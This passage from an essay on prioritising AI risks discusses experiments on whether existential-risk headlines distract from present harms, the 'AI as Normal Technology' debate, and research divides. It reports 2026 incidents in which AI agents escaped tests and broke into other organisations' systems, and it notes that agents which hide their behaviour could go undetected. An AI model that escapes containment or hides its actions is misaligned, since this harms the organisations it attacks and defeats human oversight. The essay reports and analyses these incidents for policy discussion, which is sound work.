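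Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on individuals. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in all:

- Study 1, in February, had 3,000 Americans.
- Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.
- Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential risks from AI. Others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that style would not vary between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

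The existential-risk headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate risks.

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
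| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of them were true, on average three or four would pass that test by luck, which is why the adjusted values matter.

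Only the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 suggests distraction. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. The Study 3 figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. Participants consistently rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones but rated the two about equal in impact, which is odd if they took the question literally.

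This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms. But the experiments didn't test what happens to funding, legislation or news coverage. People can worry about two risks at once, but government money and parliamentary committee time spent on one aren't available for the other. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about a petition and about AI policies, but their main results cover only capability, likelihood and impact. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also concludes that the experiments leave the question about institutions open.

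The political reaction in September 2026 doesn't settle the matter either. *The Other AIs* (Houser, 2026) argues that talk of doom helps AI companies attract money, but concedes that it has led more lawmakers to discuss regulation seriously. If the resulting laws also covered scams and deepfakes, the fear of extreme risk would have helped address present harms. Researchers could test the distraction claim by comparing government spending and the number of hearings on each risk before and after such publicity.

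### When familiar crimes crowd out a rare disaster

Price, a philosopher, has the opposite worry. His principle, "big bang, low bar", is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He wrote partly in response to a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

The principle can be written as a simple test. Let p be the probability of a disaster, L the loss it would cause, r the share of the risk that a precaution removes, and c the precaution's cost. The precaution is worth paying for if:

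p > c / (r × L)

Suppose a $10 million monitoring programme removes a tenth of the risk. If the possible loss is $1 billion, the programme is worthwhile only if the probability of that loss is above 10%. If the possible loss is $1 trillion, the probability only has to be above 0.01%.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned against launching in freezing weather, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

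One objection is that anyone could demand unlimited precautions by imagining a large enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. Many specialists do give such estimates, though the superforecasters' were much lower. The principle is most convincing as a rule for what goes on a list, because adding an entry costs almost nothing, while spending billions on a risk requires better evidence.

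Some evidence suggests that hard-to-measure risks get overlooked. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found only ten on threats to thinking skills and mental health. They suggest that researchers and companies prefer risks that are easy to identify, quick to make progress on or already regulated, though they admit that this explanation relies heavily on their own perception. The neglected risks in their study are present-day harms, so the study supports Price's worry only indirectly, by suggesting that measurable problems can draw attention away from others.

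### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor give a more detailed case for concentrating on familiar risks. In their 2025 essay, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but spread gradually and under human control. They expect organisations to trust an AI system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable on less important ones. On that view, no organisation would trust important decisions to a robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly.

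"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the question. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no observation made today could show whether it will happen.

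The essay recommends resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Measures that build resilience include early-warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger defences against hacking. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of these measures to be useful no matter how AI turns out.

They oppose what they call nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in a few hands through licences, export controls or a ban on freely downloadable models. They argue that the knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread, and that if everyone relied on a few models, one flaw could affect everyone. But they acknowledge that freely available models, which help defenders and prevent a few companies from gaining too much power, could also make an uncontrollable system harder to contain. This conflict is an argument for a shared list, since officials who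 each handled one risk might never notice that their policies worked against each other.

Critics have attacked several parts of this argument:

- The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that people can label some risks "speculative" and then give them low priority. The asteroid example supports this objection, because astronomers responded to the uncertainty by studying the asteroid more closely. Narayanan and Kapoor do want more research, so the real dispute is over which precautions to take before the results are in.
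- Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts their view of AI's slow effect on jobs but thinks its unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary regulation. They replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that freely available models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions gain little time.
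- *AI is not normal technology* argues that a technology can have gradual effects at first without being normal, though it allows that their policy conclusions may be right for other reasons.

The reply to Thompson also concedes that governments have invested little in resilience. This is partly because resilience requires many agencies to cooperate, while restricting a company may take only one order.

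The essay's argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as misinformation and deepfakes, according to a review in the online law journal Jotwell.

The events of July 2026 led Kapoor and Narayanan to revise some of their views. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. These concessions are important because their 2025 argument relied on tests to catch unreliable systems before they could do serious damage, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

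They still see the incidents as mainly a security problem. They would make companies liable for what their agents do and put extra money into controlling agents rather than aligning them. They also say the incidents support their expectation of gradual change, because the behaviour was discovered while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm. That is a fair reading of the known cases, but those cases would not include any agents that hid their behaviour successfully.

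### Two research fields that rarely meet

The argument over distraction is partly a dispute between AI ethics researchers, who concentrate on bias, injustice and other harms that people already experience, and AI safety researchers, who mostly study technical failures and the dangers of more capable systems. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, collected up to July 2025.

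A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the paper engaged with the other field's arguments and one for how far it combined the two fields' concerns. A score of 3 or 4 counted as high.

| Type of paper | Engagement | Combination | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 95.4% of the total |
| Coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Bridging | High | High | 59 |
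| Confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Open hostility is rare in published research, though ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational. About 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never referred to the other field.

The 95.4% figure doesn't measure deliberate avoidance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a refusal to engage, but a paper on making image recognition more reliable would also count as disengaged, even if its authors had no reason to discuss ethics. They checked 272 of the model's classifications. Their agreement with the model was modest at first and became substantial only after they read its reasons and changed some of their own scores.

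They also found concerns that the two fields share, including how to explain a model's decisions, whether tests measure what they are supposed to, and how to prevent malicious use. A compiler who reads only one field could miss much of the research in the other. For instance, safety papers would be more useful for assessing an agent's escape, and ethics papers for working out which groups a scam or a false video hurts most.

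### One list with separate columns

A reasonable compromise is to publish one list with separate columns for evidence, severity, reversibility and responsibility, and no overall score. Readers can then see all four risks together without mistaking a severe possibility for a well-documented one. The table fills in these columns for loss of control, with separate rows for a brief escape and a permanent one because the evidence for them differs greatly.

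| Scenario | Evidence | Severity | Reversibility | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents escape a test and break into other organisations' systems | Documented cases at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 | Stolen data and repair costs, with no known injuries | People regained control in every known case, sometimes slowly | Developers, through better containment and monitoring; regulators, through liability and reporting rules |
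| AI systems that people can't stop cause a catastrophe | No cases; experiments, arguments and conflicting expert estimates | Could exceed any threshold in use, up to human extinction | Extremely costly or impossible | Developers, before release; governments, through standards and emergency plans; operators of power grids and hospitals, by limiting what agents can access |

Separate columns let critics see which one a minister relied on and challenge that choice, which is much harder when one score combines everything. Ministers still have to weigh steady losses from fraud against a possible disaster.

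Many readers will take the risk in the first row to be the most important. Alphabetical order avoids this if the introduction explains it. Each row should also have a date, since the evidence on loss of control changed within weeks in 2026.
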